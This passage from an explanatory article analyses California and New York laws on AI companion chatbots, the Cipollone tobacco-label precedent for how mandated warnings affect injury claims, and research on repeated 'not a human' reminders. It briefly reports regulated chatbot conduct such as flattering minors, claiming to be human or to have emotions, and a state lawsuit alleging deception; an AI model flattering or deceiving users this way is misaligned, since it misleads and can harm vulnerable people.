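Both pioneers have already passed stricter rules for children. California's governor signed SB 1119, which includes "Adam's Law", on 10 September 2026. It replaces SB 243's duties towards minors and takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its requirements apply only from 1 July. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, operators that admit children will have to assess risks before releasing a chatbot and limit a child by default to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day. They must still remind children periodically that they are dealing with an AI, and must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot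 from claiming to be human or to have emotions.

New York's governor signed a second law on 28 October 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* lists some of the twelve features it prohibits for minors, including flattery and suggestions that the chatbot is alive. The first law, which requires notices for everyone, remains in effect. In Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, the policy analyst Justine Gluck describes the second law as a move beyond basic disclosures towards regulating design. She warns that some of the prohibited features are so vaguely defined that companies may not be able to tell ordinary conversation from a violation.

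### How a required warning can become a shield

Cigarette labels show how a warning that the government requires can take away an injured person's claim. Rose Cipollone began smoking in 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. Her family's lawsuit against Liggett and other tobacco companies reached the US Supreme Court as *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992).

A jury had found that Liggett should have warned smokers before 1966, when federal law first required a label. But it assigned Cipollone 80% of the responsibility because she had knowingly taken the risk, so her estate received nothing on that claim. The jury awarded her husband $400,000 because Liggett had broken promises in its advertising.

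The Supreme Court had to decide how the federal labels affected claims about later years. In 1965 Congress required cigarette packets to carry a caution that smoking might be hazardous, and prohibited other compulsory statements about smoking and health on the packet. The Court held that the 1965 law did not bar lawsuits for damages. In 1969 Congress strengthened the label and also prohibited states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising or promotion of correctly labelled cigarettes. The justices disagreed about this clause. The controlling opinion treated a damages award as a kind of state requirement, because it pressures a company to change its conduct.

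Smokers could therefore no longer claim that cigarette advertising after 1969 should have included more or clearer warnings, or that cheerful advertising had cancelled out the warning label. They could still sue over a company's broken promises, false statements of fact, or a conspiracy to hide the dangers. They could also sue over the company's research and testing, as long as the claim didn't depend on advertising or promotion.

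Both laws required labels, but the companies' protection came from a clause in the second law that kept states from demanding more. If Congress required every chatbot to display "AI can make mistakes" and added a similar clause, the user on warfarin might be unable to argue that the company should have mentioned the interaction with ibuprofen. She might still have a claim if the company had advertised its medical advice as safe for everyone.

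### Whether the AI laws leave injured users' claims open

The duties and remedies in California's SB 243 are explicitly "cumulative" to those in other laws and do not relieve an operator of any other obligation. A person injured by a violation can sue under SB 243 for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An operator that shows every required notice would avoid that claim but could still be sued for negligence or a defective product.

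O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025) mentions another California law, passed at the same time, that removes a way of shifting blame. AI developers and users who are sued can no longer argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Some mock jurors in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues had reasoned that way.

New York's position is less explicit. Private individuals cannot sue under its AI companion law, and Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* explains that the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund. But this does not abolish existing rights to sue. The law's five sections cover definitions, requirements, notifications, enforcement and severability, according to New York State Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models* (2025), and courts do not usually read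 a law's silence as ending ordinary injury claims.

The federal government has not given AI companies a legal shield like the one for cigarette makers either. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* notes that the order does not have the power of an act of Congress to override them. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults.

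Even where users can still sue, a company can use a required notice as evidence. American courts generally let jurors consider compliance with a safety law but don't treat it as proof that a product was safe. A companion app's lawyer could tell jurors that the user had seen a "not a human" notice several times a day for a year. This would help against a user who claims to have mistaken the chatbot for a person, but it wouldn't do much to answer a claim about a wrong dose, or about a design that encouraged dependence in someone who knew it was a machine.

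### The objection to repeated reminders

Linnea Laestadius, who works in public health, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, doubt that these reminders help the people they are meant for. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their opinion paper. They argue that policies like New York's assume people will become less attached to a chatbot if they remember that it cannot feel anything. But several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots already know this and become strongly attached anyway. Voinea and colleagues made the same observation about fiction, though they still recommended more frequent reminders.

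The researchers think reminders could strengthen the attachment. Some people confide in a chatbot because they know it isn't human and so won't judge or gossip about them, and confiding tends to make people feel closer. Reminders could also be painful. Some users who get comfort from a chatbot are sad that it isn't a person, and reminding an isolated user of this may make them feel lonelier. The researchers fear that, in the worst case, a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own world. They mention a young person who expressed that wish in a final message before dying by suicide.

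The evidence is strongest for the first point, that knowledge doesn't prevent attachment. It does not show that reminders have no effect, because the studies examine what users know, not what happens when a message interrupts them. The possible harms are inferences from research on loneliness and confiding, and from a single tragic case. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo do not claim otherwise, and they accept that reminders may help in some situations and call for research on when to send or withhold them.

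The state lawmaker Alex Bores, who supports New York's law, told Gothamist (*NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*) that people know they are talking to an AI but gradually start to treat it like a human, and that a reminder interrupts this process. On this view, the reminder helps more by interrupting users than by informing them. The idea is reasonable, but there is no more direct evidence for it than for the fear that reminders do harm.

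A notice at the start of a conversation is easier to justify than one repeated every three hours. It barely inconveniences users, and it helps those who don't know what they are talking to, such as young children. The objection is to repeating the message to adults who knowingly chose a chatbot. Reminders at fixed intervals also come regardless of what the conversation is about, although the researchers expect the risk to depend on that. A reminder might do no harm during a chat about films but come at a terrible moment for somebody describing how alone they feel.

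One way to find out would be to compare adult users of the same app in New York, which requires the three-hour reminder for adults, and California, which does not. This would work only if the company hasn't switched the reminders on everywhere. Measures of loneliness and distress would be more useful than time spent in the app, since a user who logs off after a reminder may be taking a healthy break or may be more miserable than before.
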